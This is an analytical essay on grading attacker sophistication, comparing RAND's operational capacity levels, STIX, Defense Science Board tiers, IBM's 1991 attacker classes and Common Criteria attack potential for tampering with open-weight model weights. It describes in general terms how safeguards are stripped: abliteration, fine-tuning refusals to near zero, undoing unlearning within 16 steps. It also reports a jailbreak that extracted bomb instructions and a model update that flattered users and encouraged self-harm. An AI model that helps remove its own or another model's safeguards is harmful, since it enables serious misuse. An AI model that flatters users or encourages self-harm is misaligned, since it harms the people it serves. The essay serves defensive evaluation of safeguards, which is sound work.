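# Frameworks for grading attacker sophistication, applied to tampering with model weights

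## Weight tampering and what an attacker tier is meant to measure

An attacker tier is a rank in a scheme that orders attackers, or their actions, by ability or cost. Computer security has many such schemes, most of which range from amateurs to the intelligence services of large states, and biosecurity researchers similarly distinguish novices from experts. The designers of these schemes had in mind people who break into networks, steal secrets or try to work with a pathogen. A newer kind of attacker downloads a published language model and changes its weights, the numbers inside it, so that it will help with things it used to refuse. How well the older ranks describe this attacker matters because a developer who claims that a published model resists misuse has to specify which attackers it can resist.

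### What a release hands over

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Its architecture sets the form of the function, and its weights are the numbers that fill in that form, billions of them in a large model. Training sets the weights by small adjustments over an enormous body of text. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how to protect weights from theft, treats them as the product of everything expensive about a model: the data, the computation and the improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By the estimate it used, running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Anyone who has the weights can therefore run the model for roughly the price of the machines and electricity,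 without paying to develop it.

Companies such as Anthropic keep their weights on servers they control. Customers send text in and get text back, and the company can watch for abuse and close an account. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that most such releases leave out the training data and pipeline, so the common label "open source" is loose. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings with it.

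*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. OpenAI restored the previous version of its closed model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

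For open weights, a safeguard is a property trained or built into a model so that it refuses, or is unable, to help with serious harm. People often use the word more broadly. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), for example, also counts limits on who may use a model and controls on its inputs and outputs. Publishing the weights ends the limits on access, and anyone running the model themselves can switch off an external filter. The only remaining protection is what the developer put into the weights. It may be refusal, where the model has the knowledge but declines to give it, or ignorance, where the developer tried to keep the knowledge out or remove it.

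### Changing the weights

Weight tampering is a change to a model's weights that weakens a safeguard or increases a dangerous ability. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider term, model tampering, which also covers changes to activations, the intermediate values a model computes while it runs. A jailbreak, by contrast, works through the text the model receives and leaves the weights unchanged. The security firm Mindgard used a jailbreak to get Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi 2.6 to produce bomb-making instructions, after what CBS News describes as a week's work. Anyone could also jailbreak a closed model, at least until the company running it noticed.

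The changes range from quick to laborious. Direct editing alters selected weights by calculation, with little or no further training. The best-known form, called abliteration (a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration"), targets a model's tendency to refuse. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. Ordinary businesses also use it to adapt a model to their own trade or language, so an observer cannot infer intent from possession of the tools. Extended training takes longer, usually uses data collected for the purpose, and is meant to add abilities that the released model did not have.

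*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards survive tampering, distinguishes malicious tampering from accidental tampering. In the accidental kind, a developer fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally weakens its refusals. Attacker tiers apply only to malicious tampering, although both kinds produce similarly weakened weights.

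A malicious tamperer may want to make the model stop refusing or to give it knowledge or skill that it lacks. These aims require very different amounts of work, because in the first case the model already has the knowledge and the tamperer only has to remove the refusal.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, pursued both aims on gpt-oss before OpenAI released it. For the first, they cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while keeping the model's scores on a general science benchmark. They report that this took only mild adjustment of the training settings. For the second, they assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget, but not the resources to build such a model from scratch. They note that assembling some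 of the biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. The altered model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and it scored below o3 on most of OpenAI's own biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3, a closed model, to be below its "High" risk threshold.

That result comes from one model from 2025, and a more capable one might respond better to the same effort. The study also doesn't show that outsiders could achieve the first aim with few resources, since OpenAI's researchers used the company's own training system for both aims. Casper and colleagues provide better evidence on that point, counting thousands of text models in circulation that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

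The two aims can also be hard to tell apart from outside. Che and colleagues applied eight published methods for making a small open model "unlearn" hazardous biology, and found that fine-tuning could undo even the best of them within 16 training steps, because the methods had hidden the knowledge without removing it. Casper and colleagues report that models resist much longer when their developers filtered whole scientific fields out of the original training data. So an attacker facing a model that seems to lack hazardous knowledge may have little work to do or a lot, depending on how the developer kept that knowledge out of the model's answers.

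### What a tier is for

Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. Defenders can only hope to make harmful tampering "sufficiently onerous", which means little without specifying the attacker. A defence ministry can easily supply a month of skilled work that a curious teenager cannot.

An attacker tier lets outsiders test a more specific claim than "this model is safe", namely that a safeguard holds against a particular kind of attacker. This works only if the tier gives the number of people, their training, their budget and their time in enough detail for someone else to imitate the attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect AI companies' research secrets, describes the purpose as working out what an organisation would have to do if it wanted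 to secure a given asset against an adversary of a given capability. The tier does not settle whether the organisation should want that. Similarly, the first of the UK AI Security Institute's five steps for evaluating safeguards is to state clearly what they must achieve. The institute's example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, relies on an estimate of the effort that malicious actors would need to get past the safeguards.

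To test such a claim, an evaluator has to translate X into a tampering budget, meaning the training steps, examples, computation and trial runs that the mock attacker may use. According to Casper and colleagues, research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. These figures are hard to compare because one step usually uses several examples. Two teams can therefore both say that a safeguard "resists fine-tuning" while assuming quite different attackers.

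Descriptions of an attacker tier usually cover skill, money, time, people, access and persistence. Two kinds of skill matter for weight tampering. Modification skill is the machine-learning ability needed to change a model's weights for a chosen purpose, and domain skill is ability in the field where the harm would occur, such as virology or network intrusion. Money pays for computation and data, and sometimes for other people's skill. More time allows more attempts, and more people can make attempts in parallel. Access matters a lot in a theft, where an employee with a password may start far ahead of a more skilled outsider, but everyone already has access to the weights of an open-weight model. Persistence is the willingness to continue after failure. It differs from time, since an attacker with a free year may still give up after the first bad result.

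Definitions of attacker tiers usually omit motive. NIST, the US standards agency, lists attackers' motivations, resources and constraints as factors that determine risk in the second public draft of its guidance on misuse risk (NIST AI 800-1). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users of open-weight models will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is the few who are highly motivated. A tier based on resources accounts for skill but not for how many people at that level would want to try.

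### Actors, operations and attacks

Schemes with similar labels may rank different things. Tse and colleagues rank actors. Their scale runs from ordinary users, who use off-the-shelf tools and change no weights, to skilled developers, who can fine-tune on a single machine. Above them are professional teams that can retrain and edit a whole model, and then well-resourced actors whose money, data and computing power are comparable to a model developer's. RAND's five levels, OC1 to OC5, rank operations. Each level describes a single effort with its own staff, budget and duration, so the same hacker group can run operations at different levels. Analysts can also rank the attack itself, regardless of who carries it out, for example by estimating that a certain kind of web browser flaw costs $500,000 to buy or develop.

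Suppose a scientist at a state weapons laboratory spends an afternoon removing the refusals from a small published model. She ranks near the top as an actor, but her operation ranks near the bottom, and the attack requires few resources. Each ranking is correct, but a developer's promise of protection "against low-tier attackers" means something different under each.

RAND has a good objection to ranking attacks by price, which looks like the most objective choice because it requires no guess about who the attackers are. The price of an attack depends on who is paying, since a state that has already built its tools pays far less for one more attack than the full cost of developing that attack from nothing. The same holds for weight tampering, where a person who starts from someone else's published code skips most of the work.

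### One ladder, several ingredients

Any single ordered scale assumes that the ingredients rise together. RAND calls its levels "monotonic", meaning that each includes all the capacities of the levels below it, and acknowledges that this is a simplification. If every attacker is scored on each of the six ingredients, attacker A clearly outranks attacker B when A scores at least as high on every ingredient and higher on at least one. If A leads on some and B on others, the scores alone do not rank them. The scores therefore give only a partial order, but a single scale requires a total order.

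Whether skill or money makes an attacker more dangerous depends on the model and the kind of tampering. A doctoral student in machine learning with an old laptop would probably remove the refusals from a small model sooner than a millionaire with no technical skill. But the student could not afford to train new abilities into a very large model. The millionaire could hire a team to do it, given time and a willingness to tell several strangers what the work is for. RAND's third level groups criminal syndicates with insiders who have few resources but a great deal of access, on the ground that defending against either takes a comparable investment.

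The attacker also doesn't have to be one person. Suppose that Ana, who works in machine learning, removes the refusals from an open-weight model over a weekend and posts the altered copy online. Months later Ben, who has never trained a model, downloads it and asks questions that the original would have declined to answer. Ana, the modifier, needs modification skill but may know nothing about viruses or networks. Ben, the user, needs a computer that can run the copy, and how much harm he could do depends on his domain skill and on what the model adds to it. Tse and colleagues consider this transfer between tiers more important than any single tier, because one capable team can do the difficult part for everybody else. Ben needs only one altered copy, and Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", according to CBS News,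 though many are probably repackaged copies of the same few models.

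## RAND's operational capacity levels

RAND designed its five operational capacity levels around model weights, so they seem like the obvious way to grade attackers who tamper with weights. The levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which Sella Nevo and five co-authors wrote to give AI companies and policymakers a common language for protecting weights from theft. Each level describes one operation in terms of the people involved, their expertise, the time and money they spend, and the infrastructure and access they start with.

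| Level | People | Expertise | Time | Budget | Infrastructure | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure | None |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 (syndicate) | Experienced information security professionals; insiders have much less | Several months | Up to $1 million; insiders have much less | Major cyberattack infrastructure (syndicate) | None for outsiders; significant for insiders |
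| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | Experience in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast | State resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | Years ahead of the public state of the art in those fields | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, developed over decades | State resources, plus access developed over decades |

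Each definition sets an upper limit on capability. RAND describes each level as operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" a given team, so an attacker who falls short of the OC1 description still counts as OC1. The names are illustrations, and the definition takes precedence where the two disagree. RAND also calls the levels "thresholds along a continuum", so many real operations will fall between two levels. For example, a team of thirty with $3 million and half a year doesn't exactly match any level. In such cases, RAND advises finding the level that fits best and adjusting the defences where the details differ.

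The budget ceiling rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. RAND estimates that the leading cyber nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most.

The budget covers only the specific operation, not the resources the attacker already has, which are in a separate column. A state that can reuse its existing break-in tools therefore gets much more from $10 million than a newcomer would, which is why RAND objects to ranking attacks by price.

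### Scoring the levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts to find out what an operation at each level could achieve. Twenty worked in information security: six in national security posts in government, six in the security industry and eight at frontier AI companies. The rest were six other senior staff from those companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats.

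RAND also compiled 38 attack vectors (ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights) and sorted them into nine categories. The vectors include guessing passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins. RAND included a vector if it found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

RAND then scored each vector from 1 to 5 at each level. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. The table gives the scores for six of the vectors, and its last row counts how many of the 38 vectors score above 1.

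| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking software that lacks available security updates | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Social engineering (tricking employees) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting a single flaw unknown to the vendor | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or otherwise recruiting staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Digital access to networks cut off from the internet | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
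| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Vectors scoring above 1, out of 38 | 10 | 15 | 29 | 37 | 38 |

RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even when several more steps remain, so these numbers are not the chances of stealing a model. RAND assumes the victim is an average technology company with only commonly available protections, plus any specific defence that the vector is aimed at. The scores also reflect whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and risk. They summarise expert opinion only loosely, because most experts commented on a minority of the vectors and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The experts agreed more closely about OC1 to OC3 than about the two levels of state operations, where RAND thinks most attacks never become public.

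A score also describes a single attempt. RAND warns that the combined likelihood of success rises with the number of attempts, so a low score for one amateur doesn't mean the risk from many is low. Suppose ten amateurs each try a vector with a 20% chance of success against a different company. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The chance would be lower if all ten targeted the same company, since every attempt would fail if that company lacked the weakness.

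RAND used the scores to help define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each intended to stop operations at the matching capacity level. It initially placed each defence against an attack vector in the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that vector. For example, bribery scores 1 at OC2 and 4 at OC3, and the programme for detecting disloyal employees first appears at SL3. RAND then adjusted the lists through further rounds with the experts, so the final levels also reflect judgement.

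SL1 consists of ordinary precautions such as multifactor login and screen locks. SL2 keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, SL3 limits who can reach them and makes them harder to copy through the surrounding software, and SL4 isolates their storage and puts hardware limits on how fast data can leave. RAND expects the first four levels to "likely" thwart their attackers (or most of them, at SL2 and SL4), but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND judged it infeasible to protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* later proposed purpose-built SL5 facilities for running such models, with links that physically restrict data to one direction.

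OC3 fits RAND's scale least well. A senior researcher who decides to steal the weights may be worse at hacking than the lone professional in OC2, but ranks one level higher because of their insider access. For each attack vector, RAND scores OC3 by whichever type of attacker in the category would be best at it. Some scores therefore reflect the skilled gang and others the insider, though a single OC3 attacker need not have both sets of abilities. This is reasonable for a company choosing defences, because SL3 has to hold against both, but it is less useful for judging what a particular OC3 attacker can do.

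### The same levels for a different secret

RAND has since applied the levels beyond model weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a study that reproduces the five capacity definitions unchanged and builds new security levels on them. It lists 44 attack vectors, 38 from the earlier framework and six new ones, such as reading a researcher's screen over her shoulder or getting her to reveal information in conversation. Twenty experts took part, ten at a workshop in San Francisco and ten remotely.

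The experts judged several vectors feasible at every level, including OC1, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems, talkative former employees and compromised software components. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that these attacks succeed mainly because the defender's people and processes fail, and that they require little technical sophistication. For example, someone with no hacking skills could overhear an important idea at a party.

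In the 2024 scores, by comparison, compromising the outside code that a company builds into its own software scored only 1 at OC1. The comparison is rough because the two exercises collected their ratings differently, but it illustrates how little a capacity level determines by itself. The definition of OC1 stayed the same, and what an OC1 attacker could do depended on the target and on how careless its owner was.

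In their 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider only loss of confidentiality, and mention a system's integrity only where it affects confidentiality. Weights on a company's server and an unpublished training method are both secrets that an attacker tries to obtain. The safeguards in an open-weight model are different, because the attacker already has them, along with everything else in the file, and wants to remove them. The study therefore does not establish that the levels apply to such safeguards.

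The same study also distinguishes obtaining an asset from being able to use it. A stolen training recipe is of little use to a thief who lacks the computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out, though the thief could sell it to someone better equipped. But whoever obtains stolen weights can run and fine-tune them without further research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that cheap methods applied after training could let small teams, or even individuals, increase the abilities of publicly available models. They do not assign those teams a capacity level, and it would be hard to choose one because none of the five definitions covers how well a team can train a model.

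### What release removes

The argument against using RAND's operational capacity levels for open-weight models is that the levels grade an attacker's ability to reach and take guarded weights. Once the weights are published, anyone can download them, and the remaining obstacle to tampering is whatever protection the developer trained or built into them. The levels do not measure an attacker's ability to overcome that protection.

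RAND's study covers only theft, copying and mimicry of model weights, and it excludes models whose weights don't need securing. Once a model is public, RAND notes, "there is no longer value in securing specific copies of it". The study also excludes the protection of a model's integrity and plans to limit harm after a theft. Applying the levels to published weights therefore goes beyond the use RAND proposed for them, and if they fail in that use, the failure is not a flaw in the original study.

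The exclusion covers many models. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Anyone with an internet connection and enough disk space can download one of these without using any of the 38 attack vectors, including the ten that an amateur has some chance of carrying out.

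RAND says little about what happens after a theft. It calls unrestricted abuse "eminently feasible" once an attacker has the weights, and names only two requirements: computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the attacker may be able to infer from the weights. Users of an open-weight model already have the architecture, because they need it to run the model as intended. RAND had no reason to grade this stage more finely, since it aimed to stop attackers from reaching it. How easy abuse is depends on whether the model answers freely, refuses or lacks the knowledge, and the capacity levels don't distinguish between thieves who face these different situations.

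Most of the measures in SL1 to SL5, including guards, access logs and encryption keys, protect the weights only where they are stored. A few, such as adversarial training (training on hostile inputs), which RAND includes at SL2, concern the model's own behaviour and could still work if the weights were copied elsewhere. But RAND lists them as defences for a system that its developer still controls, and does not estimate how long they would last against someone free to retrain the model.

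### Which ingredients carry over

The levels still put attackers in roughly the right order to some extent, even though their labels refer to theft, which may be irrelevant to an open-weight model. Money, people and time are useful for almost anything, and a state agency with 1,000 specialists and $1 billion can surely do more to a model than a hobbyist with $1,000 and a few days. How much the extra resources help with tampering depends on the resource.

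Budget is the easiest part of RAND's levels to apply to tampering, because money that would have bought a software flaw can instead rent computers, buy training data or pay a consultant. But the budget thresholds lose their meaning, which comes from the chances of success that RAND's scores attach to them. For example, an OC2 operation, with its $10,000, has a 60–80% chance of exploiting out-of-date software at an average technology company. RAND has no equivalent score for removing a safeguard with $10,000, and the costs of tampering may not change at the same points as the costs of theft. RAND's budgets also exclude assets the attacker already has, which for a tamperer would be suitable processors or someone else's published code rather than a thief's stock of break-in tools.

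The time available to an attacker also applies to tampering, and may matter more there than in a network intrusion. An intruder in a company's network risks discovery, and any delay gives the defender time to fix the weakness. Someone altering a downloaded model has no defender to watch for and can start again with a fresh copy after every mistake. The several weeks of an OC2 operation would therefore allow more uninterrupted attempts against an open-weight model than against a guarded server.

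Headcount is harder to judge. Extra people can collect examples, check results and pursue different approaches in parallel, but this helps much less when the job is small enough for one person. If nobody on the team knows how to train a model, adding people won't necessarily speed up the work in proportion. RAND's numbers also reflect the division of labour in espionage. A team of 100 may include people who recruit informants or enter buildings, and neither skill is needed to tamper with an open-weight model.

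The levels fail most clearly on expertise. The definitions of OC1 to OC3 specify only information security. OC4 adds human intelligence gathering and physical operations, and OC5 describes people who are years ahead of the public state of the art in "a variety of relevant professions". RAND's examples of those professions are the same three as at OC4. Machine learning doesn't appear at any level, though "a variety" arguably leaves room for it, and a large state operation against an AI company would probably include people who understand models.

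Because the levels are ceilings, an engineer who has fine-tuned language models for ten years but knows nothing about hacking falls into OC1 with the amateurs, even though she has more of the relevant skill than most OC3 gangs. The attacker that Wallace and colleagues assumed when they tested gpt-oss is also hard to place. A seven-figure computing budget puts that attacker at the top of OC3 or inside OC4, but the definitions don't cover the machine-learning expertise and training infrastructure that the attack depended on.

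Infrastructure has the same problem as expertise. OC3's "major preexisting cyberattack infrastructure" is equipment for getting into other people's systems, and a criminal group could have plenty of it without owning any processors suitable for training. Some states have large computing centres, so "state-level infrastructure" may well include training hardware, but the definition doesn't require it.

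Once attackers have the weights on their own computers, access no longer distinguishes them, so an insider whose staff access raised them to OC3 loses that advantage. An employee may still know how the developer built a safeguard, which could save some trial and error. The ability to intercept communications, which distinguishes the state levels, is of little use for altering a file the attacker already has.

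A high rank is decent evidence that an attacker could tamper with an open-weight model, because an organisation with $10 million and a year can hire any specialists it lacks. But a low rank is very weak evidence that an attacker could not, because OC1 includes both people with no relevant ability and people who train models for a living. Developers tend to want to infer inability from a low rank, so that they can say a safeguard stops amateurs.

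Someone could rebuild the levels for tampering, but they would have to change the definitions by replacing information security with machine learning, replacing cyberattack infrastructure with computing hardware, and dropping access as a criterion. Experts would then need to score ways of weakening a safeguard at each new level. The 2026 study repeated the expert scoring for a new asset but kept the original definitions, which was enough because that asset was another kind of secret.

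### A stolen model and a downloaded one

Suppose a company keeps a closed model behind SL3 defences. A criminal gang at OC3 wants a version that will help with attacks on hospitals, and so does an engineer with no hacking ability, whom the definitions put at OC1. Each of them has to complete two stages. They must first take the weights and then alter them, so the chance of ending up with an altered copy is

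P(altered copy) = P(taking the weights) × P(altering them, once taken).

The capacity level and the security level both concern the first factor, the chance of stealing the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gang has a 10% chance of stealing them and the engineer 0.1%. Suppose also that the gang, which has never trained a model, would then have a 30% chance of altering them as it wished, and the engineer 90%. The gang's overall chance is 3% and the engineer's is 0.09%, so RAND's order is correct here even though the engineer is three times as likely to succeed at altering stolen weights.

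Now suppose the company publishes the same model. The first factor becomes 1 for everyone, so the gang's chance of success rises to 30% and the engineer's to 90%. The order has reversed, although neither attacker has gained knowledge or money. This happens because publication removes the stage that RAND's levels grade, and the lower-ranked attacker is better at the stage that remains.

The example assumes that the gang can't recruit. If it hires the engineer, the engineer's advantage disappears. Budget still matters because a richer gang can hire more easily. But a gang that hired the engineer would be dangerous because of one employee's skill, which the capacity levels don't measure.

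The difficulty of theft also limits who can reach the second stage with a well-guarded closed model. They must have carried out a demanding operation, worked on the inside, or received the file from someone who did. A developer planning for the aftermath of a theft can therefore guess something about who has the weights from the security level that failed. If SL3 defences worked as designed against everyone below OC4, the weights are probably with a state, which may well have machine-learning specialists. Developers can't make a similar guess about who has a published model, because anyone can download it.

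The choice of security level for a closed model can depend on which models are already open. RAND's list of considerations includes whether comparable capabilities are available by other means. If a published model is about as good at the harmful task, an attacker with modest hacking skills has little reason to attempt the theft and would do better to download the published model and go straight to the second stage. Strong protection for the closed model would then do little to prevent that misuse, although the company may have commercial reasons to protect it anyway.

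A closed model can also become downloadable without its developer's consent. By RAND's count in 2024, this had happened once, or twice on a looser reading, to a model that was among the best available when it leaked, and nobody could undo the leak. RAND cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The capacity level then describes, at most, whoever got the weights out. Everyone who downloads the leaked file skips the first stage, just as if the company had published it.

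## Actor classes and attack scores in the security industry

RAND's capacity levels grade the theft of model weights, which is unnecessary once the weights are public. The security industry has other schemes, most of them older than RAND's, that don't start from theft, and some may describe a tamperer better. Some schemes sort attackers by identity and motive, others sort them by ability, and one scores the attack regardless of who carries it out.

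### Who the attacker is

STIX is a standard machine-readable format that organisations use to warn each other about cyberattacks, and it includes a shared vocabulary for describing the attacker. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) lists thirteen actor types, including activist, criminal, crime syndicate, disgruntled insider, spy, terrorist and nation-state. The types are not ranked, one attacker can belong to several, and organisations can add types of their own.

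An attacker's type reveals little about their ability. According to OASIS, hackers "may use advanced skills or simple attack scripts they have downloaded", and an employee who spies opportunistically can do as much damage as a professional intelligence service. If a developer claims that a model's safeguards resist criminals, the criminal could be a fraudster who has never written a program or a machine-learning engineer who has turned to fraud. An evaluator couldn't derive a tampering budget from this claim, because it doesn't specify how much training the mock attacker may do.

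The types are more useful for guessing what an attacker would want from an altered model. A crime syndicate would probably want help with fraud or network intrusion, and a terrorist might want help with a weapon, so a developer could use the types to decide which dangerous abilities to test. OASIS also lists ten motives, such as revenge, ideology, notoriety and personal gain, and argues that motive affects how long an attack lasts. For example, a vandal who wants notoriety may attack intensely and then lose interest. The vandal would also have reason to post an altered model publicly and take credit, while an attacker who wanted money might keep it private and sell access.

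STIX also describes how attackers divide their work. One actor type covers companies that build and sell attack tools and often let their customers choose the targets. A separate list of roles includes the person who writes malicious tools, the person who carries out attacks, the director who sets the goals and the sponsor who pays. In the earlier example, Ana would be a "malware author", although her product is an altered model, and Ben, who used it, would be an "agent". An analyst could record their skills and motives separately, which is harder in a scheme that describes a single operation.

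### How able the attacker is

OASIS records ability on two further scales, one for sophistication and one for resources. It separates them because a highly skilled attacker may have very few resources, and one with minimal skill may have the backing of an organised crime ring. The doctoral student and the millionaire discussed earlier differ in the same way, and with two scales an analyst can describe both without deciding who ranks higher.

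The resource scale has six levels: individual, club, contest, team, organisation and government. They describe how people organise themselves, and none specifies a sum of money. A club is a lasting group of volunteers who might exchange tips on a blog, and a contest is a brief and perhaps anonymous effort that ends when someone achieves the goal. An "individual" has the resources of an average person, so a millionaire working alone doesn't fit any level well. For weight tampering, the scale leaves out how much computation an attacker could buy.

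The seven-level sophistication scale resembles an older American scheme. In *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, divided attackers into six tiers. Attackers in Tiers I and II exploit known weaknesses, and those in Tiers III and IV discover new ones. Tiers V and VI consist of states that can spend billions of dollars and several years creating weaknesses, for instance by interfering with a product during its manufacture. OASIS's descriptions of its upper levels repeat parts of the Board's wording, so the two schemes are fairly easy to match. The last column of the table illustrates how the levels might apply to weight tampering and comes from neither body.

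| STIX sophistication | Closest Board tier | Ability in network attacks | Possible counterpart in weight tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | I | Runs tools without understanding them | Runs a model that someone else altered |
| Minimal | I | Uses well-known scripts with little understanding | Runs a published tampering tool unchanged |
| Intermediate | Between I and II | Plans attacks with other people's toolkits and makes small changes to them | Adapts published training code to a new model |
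| Advanced | II | Writes tools for publicly known weaknesses | Writes training code for a known kind of tampering |
| Expert | III | Attacks weaknesses that are not publicly known | Defeats a safeguard that has no published attack |
| Innovator | IV | Works in a well-funded team that finds new weaknesses | Works in a team that develops new kinds of tampering |
| Strategic | V | Plants weaknesses in products before they reach customers | Plants a weakness in a model before its release |

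Tier VI, which covers states that combine cyberattacks with their full military and intelligence power, has no separate level in STIX.

Both schemes treat the step from using known weaknesses to finding new ones as a major increase in ability. This makes sense for networks, where vendors usually fix a weakness once they know about it, so an attacker who relies on known weaknesses can then succeed only against organisations that haven't installed the fix. But the developer of an open-weight model can't fix copies people have already downloaded, so a published method that works on one version of the model will keep working on that version. Attackers in the lower tiers are therefore much less limited by relying on other people's discoveries.

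Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so an attacker may not need to discover a weakness. The ability to find new flaws matters most when a safeguard resists the known methods and the attacker can't do enough extra training to undo it. For removing refusals from a model with ordinary safeguards, the difference between Tiers II and III may matter little in practice.

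The top level of the STIX scale describes states that plant weaknesses before release. That isn't tampering with a published model, since the state must first influence the developer or its suppliers, and RAND's levels describe that kind of access better. OASIS also includes resources in the top two levels, although it has a separate scale for them. "Innovators" are typically well-funded teams of professionals, and "strategic" attackers are states. A lone researcher who invented a new kind of tampering would therefore be hard to place above "expert", even though she would meet the technical requirement for an innovator.

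NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) explicitly combines these ingredients in its table of adversary capability. The table has five ratings, from very low to very high, each describing an adversary's expertise, resources and opportunities. An adversary rated moderate has moderate amounts of all three and can carry out multiple successful attacks. One rated very high is very skilled and well resourced, and can create opportunities for continuous, coordinated attacks. NIST rates intent and targeting in separate tables.

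None of NIST's five rows describes a doctoral student with excellent skills and an old laptop. Publishing the weights also gives every attacker the same opportunity to work on them, so opportunity, one of NIST's three ingredients, no longer distinguishes one attacker from another. NIST's emphasis on repeated and coordinated attacks suits assessing the risk to an organisation's computer systems over time, but a tamperer needs only one success, because the altered file can be copied. An organisation could still use the NIST ratings for a quick judgement about its likely adversaries, but it would have to supply all the numbers for a test itself.

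### Attackers who hold the device

*Transaction Security System* (Abraham, Dolan and colleagues, 1991) describes IBM's cryptographic hardware for protecting financial transactions. An attacker might get hold of such a device and work on it in private, which is much closer to the situation with a downloaded model. The paper therefore sorts attackers into three classes by what each could do with the device.

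Class I consists of clever outsiders, who are often very intelligent but may not know enough about the system. They have moderately sophisticated equipment and tend to exploit existing weaknesses instead of creating new ones. Class II consists of knowledgeable insiders, who have specialised training and experience, understand parts of the system and often have highly sophisticated instruments. Class III consists of funded organisations that can assemble specialists with complementary skills, pay for the most advanced tools and recruit Class II attackers.

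Unlike an intruder in a guarded network, someone who attacks a chip on a laboratory bench or alters a downloaded model works unwatched. Any protection has to be inside the object, and the maker can't change that protection remotely. The 1991 classes suit this situation because they rank attackers mainly by knowledge, equipment and money. They also define an insider by useful knowledge rather than access.

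Tampering with a downloaded model differs from attacking a chip in how much a failed attempt sets the attacker back. Some secure hardware erases its secrets when it detects interference, and an attacker may destroy a chip while trying to open it, so each failure means they need another chip. A downloaded model doesn't detect tampering or erase itself, and the attacker can replace a spoiled copy for free.

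The classes are also too broad to specify a test. Class I covers everyone without inside knowledge or a large organisation, from a bright teenager to a professional who fine-tunes models every day. Class II attackers may have a smaller advantage than they did with hardware, because outsiders can inspect every weight in an open-weight model. Inside knowledge would matter more if the attacker needed to know what training data the developer had used or removed.

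### Scoring the attack

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smartcards and operating systems. Governments that belong to it recognise one another's certificates. Its evaluators use a measure called attack potential, which scores the effort an attack needs. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) adds up points for five factors:

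| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three months 10; four months 13; five months 15; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
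| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

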